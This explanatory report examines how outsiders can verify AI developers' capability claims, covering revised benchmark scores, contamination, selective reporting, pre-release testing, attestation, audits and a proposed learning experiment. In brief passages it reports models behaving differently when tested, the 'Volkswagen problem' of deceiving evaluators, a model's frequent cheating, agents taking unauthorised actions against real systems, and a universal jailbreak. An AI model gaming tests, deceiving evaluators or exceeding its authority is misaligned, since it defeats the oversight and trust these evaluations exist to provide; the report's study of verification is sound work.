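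Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close. The written announcement did not call Astra AGI. It relied on benchmark scores as evidence, and these scores changed several times.

*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI published it shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different figures. OpenAI told Forlini that the cause was a bug, then that it was an internet outage, and finally that it could not disclose the reason but that the reason had nothing to do with the scores. The table shows some of the changes, ending with the version online on 5 September. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics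 problems from Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level.

| Result | First version | Republished version | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks on recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
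| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

OpenAI sent journalists a draft that listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, but the published announcement listed it as 99.9%. ARC Prize had measured both scores, at different reasoning settings.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also found last-minute changes unsurprising, but wanted companies to say what they had changed whenever they revise a score.

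Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". The industry calls this "benchmaxxing". They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation gives almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

A fall from 4.2% to 2% could come from two answers on a test with 100 questions, but would take about 110 on a test with 5,000. Sol's rate fell by a similar amount at the same time, which suggests that OpenAI changed something about the test or its scoring rather than getting a lucky run. The FrontierMath percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Fable's fall of nearly ten points would be only four problems.

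The changes don't look like a consistent attempt to favor Astra. Some helped Sol or Anthropic's models, and most of the figures that had made Astra look better soon returned to their original values. But those reversals also make it hard to accept that the changes were all "fixes".

Sol's score for attacking recent software flaws is the most puzzling. OpenAI told Forlini that it might change the score from 11.5% back to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. The announcement now gives 5.5%, but according to a footnote, that figure is an artefact of a 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol's maximum setting would not face. Astra scored 39%, which is about 7 times the lower figure and 3.4 times the higher one.

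### Undefined terms

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that Brockman gave no test, threshold or particular definition of AGI. Neither did Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who announced that "AGI has arrived". A critic who finds something Astra can't do therefore doesn't know whether it counts against the claim.

One of the definitions of AGI that OpenAI has given elsewhere is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but this doesn't solve the problem. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans this means, what they would be worse at, and which tools and memory the AI system may use.

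More technical terms can be just as unclear. "Hallucination" usually means making false statements with confidence, but tests count it differently. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's internal test and 51% on a test by the company Artificial Analysis, according to Live Science. Astra did much better than Sol on both tests. But a customer who wants to know how often Astra will invent a figure in a Tally report can't use either number without knowing what questions the test included and what counted as an error.

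### Chosen demonstrations

A company that shows a successful demonstration rarely says how many attempts failed or which tasks it tried first. OpenAI's announcement included clips of Astra using design software and completing office work. According to a footnote, the clips are edited excerpts. An edited clip can show that Astra did something, but not how often it fails or how much help it needed in the parts OpenAI cut.

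How much a demonstration should change someone's mind depends on how often a system without the claimed ability would give the same demonstration. Suppose 1,000 startups claim that their systems can teach themselves any skill, and 1% of the claims are true. Suppose also that a system with the ability would give an impressive demonstration 90% of the time, and a system without it would do so 30% of the time, because its developer can choose an easy task, prepare for it and show the best attempt.

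Nine of the ten real systems would then give the demonstration, but so would 297 of the 990 others. The chance that a claim is true, given the demonstration, is

9 / (9 + 297) ≈ 3%.

The demonstration has tripled the odds, but the claim is still very probably false.

More demonstrations help only if they could have failed independently. Three independent ones would raise the chance that the claim is true to about 21%. But if the same developer picks all three, whatever let the system pass the first without the ability probably lets it pass the others too. A demonstration that is harder to pass without the ability, such as one where a stranger picks the skill on the day, helps much more. If only 1% of the systems behind false claims could pass it, a single success would raise the chance from 1% to about 48%.

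These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks highly of Tarifi might start above 1%. Tarifi founded Google's first generative AI team, which is a good reason to take the work seriously. But most of the evidence still has to come from the demonstrations, and other systems had learned the game Sokoban years earlier.

Companies also choose which test results to put first. OpenAI's announcement opens with near-perfect scores on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's table also includes Artificial Analysis's general index, on which Astra scored 61.2, Sol 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 65.7. Live Science presents Astra's flat result on that index as contradicting OpenAI's figures, but the results come from different tests and don't conflict. Still, a reader who stopped after the opening would get a very different impression of Astra.

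### The best of several runs

Suppose a developer runs a model six times on the same benchmark. All six runs are equally good on average, but luck makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the six will be above the true average by

1.27 × 2 ≈ 2.5 points.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of runs. The best of 20 would be about 3.7 points too high.

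Reporting the best of several runs can make a model appear better than an equally good rival that was run fewer times. If a developer reports the best of six runs for its own model and runs the rival only once, its own model will come out ahead six times in seven, because each of the seven runs is equally likely to score highest.

OpenAI states that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across reasoning settings. This is reasonable when the best setting improves the model and customers can choose it, but when the settings perform about equally, picking the highest score mostly selects for luck. On ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, Astra's scores at the six settings average 98.3%, and the best is 1.6 points higher. By chance alone, the best of six equally good runs with the same spread would be about 1.3 points above their average. Picking the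 best score therefore probably raised the published 99.9% somewhat, but the average is so high that this hardly affects what the result shows about Astra.

### Unreleased models

Outsiders can't repeat a test on a model they can't use. Integral AI's model is the clearest case, because a year after the announcement nobody outside the company appears to have tested it. The eventual release of Genesis may not settle the matter, because the released model might differ from the one the company tested in 2025. Integral AI could say that this difference explains a failure to learn a new skill, while a success might come from an ability added since the test.

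Releasing a product doesn't completely remove this obstacle. OpenAI tested Astra's most dangerous cybersecurity abilities without the safeguards in the released version. That version refuses to create working attacks, so ordinary customers can't check whether Astra is able to. OpenAI has a good reason for the refusal, but the public has to rely on OpenAI and the experts it gives access to.

### Undisclosed training data

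A high score is easier to interpret if outsiders know what the model trained on, but leading developers generally keep this secret. The training data may include test material, which is called contamination. In the simplest case, the model trained on the exact questions and can repeat the answers.

OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Descriptions of old flaws are widely available, and OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen them in training. It therefore built a version from 20 flaws of the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39%. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the new test could also be harder, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws in it may not allow the required attack at all. An outsider can't tell how much each explanation contributes without knowing what Astra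 saw in training.

Training on invented tasks that resemble those in a test can undermine the test even if the developer has never seen it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, and cites as evidence Gemini 3's unprompted use of the benchmarks' colour code.

The public ARC puzzles and their colour code have been on the web for years, so the colour code is better evidence that Gemini was exposed to ARC material in general than that it was trained on look-alike puzzles. It also doesn't show how much the exposure raised Gemini's score.

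Look-alikes could defeat even a secret test. Suppose office programs can have 30 possible quirks, such as locking a column when the user seals a sheet, and each program has four of them. That makes 27,405 combinations, so a developer that generates a million practice programs at random will cover each combination about 36 times on average. Even if the private test uses a program that nobody has published, the model will have practised on programs with the same four quirks.

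This isn't a serious problem for a claim that a model can use office programs, because the model really can use programs of that kind. But it invalidates a claim that the model can learn an unfamiliar program, because the program is no longer unfamiliar. The test may even show what looks like very fast learning. After a few clicks, the model recognises which four quirks the program has and its performance jumps, but it learned how to handle those quirks during training. If Tally had a thirty-first quirk that wasn't in the training, the model might be unable to handle it.

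People also bring experience to a new program, so a fair test can't require that a system know nothing relevant. The question is how far the new task is from anything in the system's training. Tarifi is therefore right to insist on unseen skills, but this makes Integral AI's claim harder to check, because an outsider would need the system's whole training history to know that a skill was unseen.

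### Tests the developer pays for or can see

FrontierMath is meant to be hard to contaminate because its problems are original and mostly secret. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on it, compared with around 2% for earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, acknowledged that it should have been more open. It said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems and had no access to a separate set.

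There is no public proof that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test even without training on it. It can try several versions of a model on the problems and keep the one that does best, which inflates the score just as reporting the best of several runs does. It can also see which kinds of mathematics appear most often in the test and look for more training data on them.

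In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and found a score of about 10%. This result could not settle whether OpenAI's earlier figure was accurate, because OpenAI's test had allowed more computing power, Epoch AI used a newer set of problems, and the released model was not the December model.

Company funding alone doesn't make a test unreliable, since someone has to fund the work and companies have the most obvious reason to. The funding matters most when it is secret or comes with access to the answers. Outsiders could have taken both into account in December 2024 if they had known about them.

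### A tested version that differs from the released one

Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known example of a company promoting one version of a model and releasing another. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed in small print that this rank belonged to an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The version that anyone could download came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

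Meta denied manipulating its results, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them, as Forlini recounts. Outsiders could discover the difference because Meta had released the model's weights. If a model ran only on its developer's computers, they would have to infer such a difference from its behaviour.

Smaller differences are common, and companies often disclose them. In one cybersecurity comparison, OpenAI's scores for Claude Fable came from Claude Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. In its health comparison, OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5 whenever Fable 5.1 refused a question, so the score labelled "Fable 5.1" partly reflects another model's answers. Both are reasonable ways to handle refusals, and OpenAI explains them in footnotes. But people usually copy the score into articles and sales presentations without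 the footnote.

### Claims that a model can't do something

Sceptics face some of the same difficulties when they claim that a system lacks an ability. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that there must be trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra can't. Walsh may well be right, but a failed attempt would show this only if the tester had given Astra a fair chance, since better elicitation might reveal the ability.

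If a system fails a task 20 times in a row and the attempts are independent, its success rate is unlikely to be above 14%. But this conclusion applies only to the prompt, tools and harness the tester used. Another 1,000 failures under the same conditions would make the estimate more precise, but wouldn't show what would happen under different ones.

Changing the test conditions can greatly change the result. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the model's ability to perceive the grid and use the controls had not been limiting it, though someone who saw only the 0% might have concluded that it had. However, the harness supplied some of the strategy, so the 97.1% doesn't show that the model could have found that strategy by itself. Good elicitation removes obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, but it can be hard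 to distinguish this from giving away the solution.

Testers can also create obstacles without noticing. The 300-turn limit roughly halved Sol's score for attacking recent software flaws. The Decoder reports that part of the dispute over Sol's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 in July was whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface without the memory features that Anthropic's interface already offered. Safeguards can hide an ability too. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of several biology and chemistry comparisons because the models refused most of the questions, and counting refusals as wrong answers would have made them appear to lack the knowledge.

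Models may also perform differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

The strength of a claim that an AI system lacks an ability depends on how thoroughly people have looked for that ability. If Astra fails to learn Tally in one afternoon of testing with a basic prompt, that is weak evidence that it can't. The evidence would be much stronger if several teams had spent weeks trying different harnesses, with the manual available and no refusals or time limits interfering, and Astra had still made the same mistakes in every new report.

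## Ways to verify a claim from outside

How much an outsider can verify depends mainly on how much access the developer gives. An outsider can check some claims without any access, because the system's output proves them. To check others, an outsider has to use the system, test it before release, read its training records, or have it run on hardware that the developer can't tamper with.

### Checking outputs

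Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years, but anyone can check them in a moment by multiplying them, without trusting whoever found them.

Outsiders can also check a mathematical proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's AI agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid starting at rest under a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

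Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the software Lean confirmed the 166-page proof before mathematicians had finished working through it. In a Lean proof, every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. To know that the theorem is true, a reader has to trust that program and confirm that the formal statement matches the official problem, but doesn't have to follow the argument.

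It doesn't show how independently the agents found the proof. By OpenAI's account, the effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI staff chose the problems and told some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. The agents then solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, received this kind of guidance and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

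The agents produced the mathematics, but people made several of the decisions about where to direct the effort.

The credit dispute raises a second question about independence. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who took part in a personal capacity. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to Navier–Stokes only after hearing about this work. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". But the two sides partly agree on the timing, because OpenAI says it later realised that the rumour that prompted its effort was about Buckmaster and Alpöge.

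They disagree more about what OpenAI's model might have learned from the two mathematicians. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Buckmaster says the pair had put all their drafts into Codex, and that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but can't rule it out. Live Science reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

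OpenAI also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that even the Euler results are different, because Buckmaster and Alpöge's version includes an outside force and the agents' version doesn't. This is good evidence against copying but weaker evidence against a smaller influence, since a hint about which approach works could still lead to a different proof.

Lean would accept the same proof whether the agents found it unaided or copied it, so it can't show which happened. OpenAI's prompts and the 2.7 million messages between the agents would show how much people steered the work, and OpenAI says it offered to let Buckmaster and Alpöge see all the prompts. Only the training data would show whether the drafts reached the model.

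Anyone with a computer can rerun the Lean check. Repeating the discovery would require a model that OpenAI hasn't released. It would also cost millions of dollars, according to the company's estimate in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Claims about learning are harder to check from outputs than claims about mathematics, because a correct Tally report looks the same whether the system learned the rule about the discount column from experience, had it in its weights from the start, or got it from an engineer.

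### Testing through a public interface

Once a developer sells access to a system, outsiders can choose the tasks and control much of the harness, including the contents of the model's memory. They can therefore measure how much notes or context improve the system's performance by running it with and without its memory.

Repeating a developer's test can also reveal a false or unrepresentative score. Suppose a developer reports that its system built 83 of 100 Tally reports correctly. If an outsider runs a similar test and gets 78, chance could easily explain the difference. A result of 60 would be very unlikely by chance, so the two tests probably differ in some way, such as the model, the settings or the difficulty of the reports, but the score alone doesn't show which.

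In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using repeated tests to check whether the model on sale behaves like the one evaluators tested earlier. Similar scores make it more likely that the two are the same, but don't prove it, because different models can score alike.

Outsiders who use the public interface can't see what the model trained on. If a system improves over several weeks, they also can't tell whether it learned from experience or the developer quietly replaced the model. Testers can keep their tasks private, as ARC Prize does, but this may not always make a score more meaningful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers, benchmarks and customers. Keeping benchmark details private brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved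 them further from it on a few. The simulation is simplified, so it doesn't show that this happens in real markets, though it is a reason to look for the effect there.

Testing through a public interface is fairly cheap. Running GPT-6 Astra on one of ARC-AGI-3's private sets of 55 games would cost about $19,000, at about $340 a game. GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $4,000, at $75 a game. Designing good tasks and paying people to attempt them for comparison can cost much more.

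### Testing before release

Some developers let outsiders test a model before it goes on sale. The testers can warn of dangerous abilities while the developer still has time to act, and the developer can switch off safeguards that would hide what the model can do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in this way. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. After six hours of work, its experts also found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute couldn't test the final safeguards properly, so its findings about the safeguards applied only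 to an earlier version.

Testers may also have too little time. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators report inconsistent access that lasts days, not weeks. A few days may be enough to test whether a model can attack a network, but they aren't enough to test whether it gets better at an office job over three months.

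Testing can itself cause harm. Schwab and colleagues report that, across ten evaluation runs, the UK institute recorded 19 events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Tests therefore need secure environments, which add to the cost, as do expert staff and any delay to the launch.

### Inspecting training records and weights

An outsider needs the developer's records to find out whether a skill was new to a system. For Tally, an inspector would search the training data for the manual and for practice programs with similar quirks, and check the logs of later training for signs of human help. Software can find exact copies quickly, but similar tasks are harder to search for because the inspector has to decide how similar a task must be to count as earlier practice.

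The records may also be incomplete or false. Scher and Thiergart describe checking them by repeating part of the training and comparing the resulting weights with the developer's. If they match, the recorded data and procedure do produce the developer's weights for that part of the training. An exact match is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, and parallel processors may add them in a different order each time. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that exact repetition therefore requires fixing the whole numerical procedure.

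An inspector can compare copies of a model's weights from before and after a practice period to see whether they changed, though the weights can't be read like notes. If the weights didn't change, any learning must be in the notes or context. If they did, the inspector can restore the old weights and test whether performance falls. With access to the weights, the inspector can also elicit the model's abilities more thoroughly, for example by briefly training it on a task it has always failed.

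This access is risky for the developer, because someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for it and remove its safeguards. Inspectors would probably have to work on the developer's premises. They could also interview the people who trained the model, which would take fewer resources. Scher and Thiergart think these interviews could start within a year of an agreement to allow them, but they depend on what staff remember and are willing to say.

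### Attestation

Attestation is technical proof that a specific test was run on a specific model and gave the stated result. Suppose a developer wants to prove that its system built 83 of 100 Tally reports correctly, but it won't share the model's weights and the testers won't share the reports.

The first step is to make a fingerprint of the model with a hash function, a program that turns the file of weights into a short string of characters. Changing even one weight would almost certainly give a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The developer publishes this fingerprint, and the testers publish fingerprints of their reports and scoring program.

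Next, both sides load their material into a sealed computing environment, called a trusted execution environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the memory, so even the people who run the machine can't read it. The processor makes its own fingerprint of the environment's contents, which the testers can compare with the published fingerprints to confirm that the right model is taking the right test.

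Finally, the processor signs a report with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The report includes the fingerprints, the result and a fresh random number chosen by the testers. The random number prevents the developer from presenting an old report as a new one. Anyone can check the signature, which would no longer match if the developer changed the result from 83 to 93.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype of this approach that publishes results in a public registry. Running benchmarks in it cost 2.2 times as much as running them on ordinary processors, and 21.7 times as much as on the graphics processors that usually run AI models. The second figure is high largely because the prototype's sealed environment ran on ordinary processors. Some graphics processors also support sealed environments, so the cost could fall.

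A signed result is still only as good as the test, and it doesn't show whether the model trained on similar tasks. It also doesn't prevent the developer from running the test 20 times and publishing the best result. The testers can prevent this by issuing one random number for each permitted run and publishing how many they issued.

A learning system's fingerprint changes whenever its weights or notes change. Testers would therefore need a fingerprint before and after each practice session, along with a signed record of everything that entered the system in between. Otherwise, a developer could add the missing lesson by hand and claim the system had learned it.

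Outsiders also usually can't reproduce the output. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* reports an experiment in which altering a result made its signature invalid, as intended. But the signature only ties the result to a particular state of the machine, and doesn't show that the model would give the same answer again. The experiment also used a label in place of a fingerprint of real weights, so it tested the signing but not the identification of a model.

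In 2026, customers of the largest AI providers could not get attested test results as a standard service. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined May 2026 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. OpenAI, Google and Amazon offered customers tools that report evaluation results, but none of the three signed the results. Google and Amazon sold sealed environments as general computing products, but not through their standard AI model services. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, since the technology for sealed environments already exists, and estimates that AI services could adopt it within two or three years.

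Attestation also relies on the chip being secure. If someone extracts its secret key, they can sign false results. Scher and Thiergart were unsure in 2024 whether existing AI chips could withstand a government trying to extract the key. Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that would let a developer prove that a particular model produced an output without revealing the weights or relying on a secure chip. Ansari reports that they work for small models but are still far too slow and expensive for leading ones.

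### Who tests now, and who gives them access

Most outside evaluators depend on a developer's permission for anything beyond the public product. METR tests models before release under voluntary arrangements. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies, but Transformer describes their pre-release tests as something companies allow. Schwab and colleagues say the UK institute has no legal mandate and tests only the models companies choose to submit. Epoch AI does much of its testing on models that anyone can use, so it needs permission less often.

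An evaluator who criticises a developer too harshly might lose access to its next model. The developer doesn't need to make an explicit threat, because the evaluator knows that the developer controls access. Evaluators still publish unwelcome findings, such as METR's report of frequent cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, but outsiders can't see which tests a developer turned down.

Funding can create a similar problem. Taxpayers fund the UK and US bodies, which makes them financially independent of developers but not of politics. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It also has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Epoch AI has taken money from OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath.

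Dave and colleagues note that evaluators can have a conflict of interest when they work for the companies they assess. They cite minimum conditions proposed by the AI Evaluator Forum, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when evaluators should step aside. The rule on payment matters most, because an evaluator who earns a bonus for a good result has a direct reason to find one.

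### Proposals for audits

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts go beyond testing models and verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, including training processes, internal records and interviews with staff. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an audit's readers still have to take on trust.

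Level 1 is the best of current practice, a time-limited audit of a particular system that relies heavily on what the company provides. At Level 2, auditors get more of the company's confidential information and examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say that Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. Level 4 would be thorough enough to rule out significant deception by the company.

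Deception is a practical concern because a system can behave differently during a test. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A system can deceive evaluators more easily in a brief test than under continuous monitoring of ordinary use.

Brundage and colleagues also propose requiring auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Each report would state its scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions, and its findings would expire once the system changed enough to invalidate them.

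The proposal covers safety and security, so it wouldn't automatically apply to a claim that a system teaches itself new skills. But the same access would let auditors check that claim. Such a claim also becomes a safety matter when a developer says that a model is below a threshold for self-improvement.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes this kind of auditing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from employees of leading AI companies and from the AI Underwriting Company. These donors may have useful inside knowledge, but an institute that wants to be independent of the industry has to be careful about taking money from people in it.

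### What the law requires

Few laws require an outsider to check an AI system. Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the EU, the UK, Japan and Brazil, and found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Of these, 90 allowed self-assessment and 30 allowed assessment by an independent third party, with some allowing either. Only six provisions were in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, placed a duty on the company that built the model.

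The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, which means trying to make them fail. The EU's AI Office can investigate and impose fines, but according to Schwab and colleagues, the law does not require developers to involve a third party. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that some people nevertheless read the Act and its code of practice as implying a need for independent auditors. The code is more detailed than the Act, but it binds only the companies that sign it.

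California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to involve any.

Both laws focus on danger, so they could require a developer to assess whether a model might help someone attack a power grid, but not to prove that it learns office programs as well as advertised. False advertising laws might cover that claim if it is specific enough for a court to find it false.

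### An experiment for the full claim

Nobody appears to have tested the full claim that a system can plan and learn what it needs to learn. The following experiment illustrates how outsiders could test it.

The developer first freezes the system's weights, harness and notes, and publishes a fingerprint of them. The testers then draw a field, such as warehouse scheduling, from a long list and write 173 small scheduling programs, each with different rules. If they chose the field before the freeze, the developer could train the system on thousands of similar programs.

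For each program, the system gets an incomplete manual, a practice copy and six hours to study. The testers tell it that it will have to produce a week's schedule, but it has to work out which features matter. It then gets one attempt at the real job. Some actions in the program can't be undone, so a system that doesn't look ahead will often fail. The testers log every human message, restart and repair, and count any run that needed forbidden help as a failure.

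The testers run the experiment under four conditions, or arms, starting from the same frozen system each time. The success rates in the table are invented.

| Arm | What happens | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The system chooses what to study and keeps what it learns | 55% |
| Memory wiped | The system studies normally, but testers erase what it learned before the job | 30% |
| Random topics | Testers assign topics at random from the manual | 40% |
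| Expert topics | A person who knows the program chooses the topics | 60% |

Learning raised success by 25 points, the difference between the normal and wiped arms. The system's own choice of topics raised it by 15 points compared with the random arm. If the normal and random arms had scored the same, the system would still have learned, but there would be no evidence that it could tell what it needed to learn. The expert arm shows how much better its choices could have been.

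These comparisons don't isolate planning. A system in the expert arm might study the right topics and still fail because it couldn't put the actions in order. To test for this, the testers could give the system each program's complete rules and count how often it produced a valid plan.

The number 173 comes from a standard formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, whose average is p̄:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)².

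For a rise from 40% to 55%, this gives about 173 independent tasks per arm. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a smaller difference, such as the five-point gap between the normal and expert arms, would take more than 1,500 tasks per arm. Comparing the normal arm with all three others creates more chances for a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises the requirement from 173 to about 231.

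The tasks have to be independent. If the system studied one program and then did 173 jobs in it, a single good note could help with all of them. Testers could save effort by setting ten jobs per program, but would then need more jobs overall. With a correlation of 0.3 between jobs in the same program, they would have to multiply the total by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7,

which gives about 640 jobs in 64 programs for each arm.

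A computer can check whether a schedule breaks any rules. If some of the scoring requires judgement, outside experts should do it without knowing which arm a schedule came from. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes useful precautions, such as fixing the main test set before each run and measuring how far experts agree. In its test on AI news reporting, two experts judging neutrality had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper comes from a company that sells evaluations, but these precautions make sense regardless.

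The four arms require 692 runs. At $75 each, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra cost per ARC-AGI-3 game, the runs would cost about $52,000, although six hours of study could make each one much more expensive. Writing 173 programs and paying experts to choose topics might cost more than the computing. A system that learns by writing notes could take the test through a public interface. If it learns by updating its weights, the testers would also need the developer to restore the frozen version between runs, and attestation or an inspector to confirm the restoration.

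A good result would apply to scheduling programs of this kind. Repeating the experiment in several randomly drawn fields would support a broader claim.

### Developers' objections

Developers have good reason to protect their training methods, because competitors could copy them. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict contracts. An AI developer could let a few auditors read sensitive records on its premises and publish only their conclusions. The testers in the four-arm experiment wouldn't need to see the training data, because they choose the field after the freeze.

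Security is a harder objection, because each additional person with access to the weights could steal them or have their computer broken into. Sealed environments reduce the risk, but they may not stop a determined government. For most claims about capability, though, testers don't need a copy of the weights if they can use the model and control its memory. Developers can reserve deeper access for claims that tests can't settle.

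Cost matters most to small companies. Tens of thousands of dollars is little to OpenAI, which spent millions on the Navier–Stokes problem, but a significant expense for Integral AI, which was trying to raise about $10 million. A small company could start with one field and two arms, and make a narrower claim. Brundage and colleagues accept that deeper audits will always cost more and that auditors should concentrate on the cases where those audits matter most.

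Delay is a serious problem when models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a two-month audit of the first would describe a model that already had a successor. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes decisions, at regular intervals, and using automated monitoring and quicker reviews for new models. Some delay before release may be justified to check whether a model is dangerous. If the only concern is whether the model learns as well as the developer says, the developer can release it on time and label the claim untested until outsiders have checked it.
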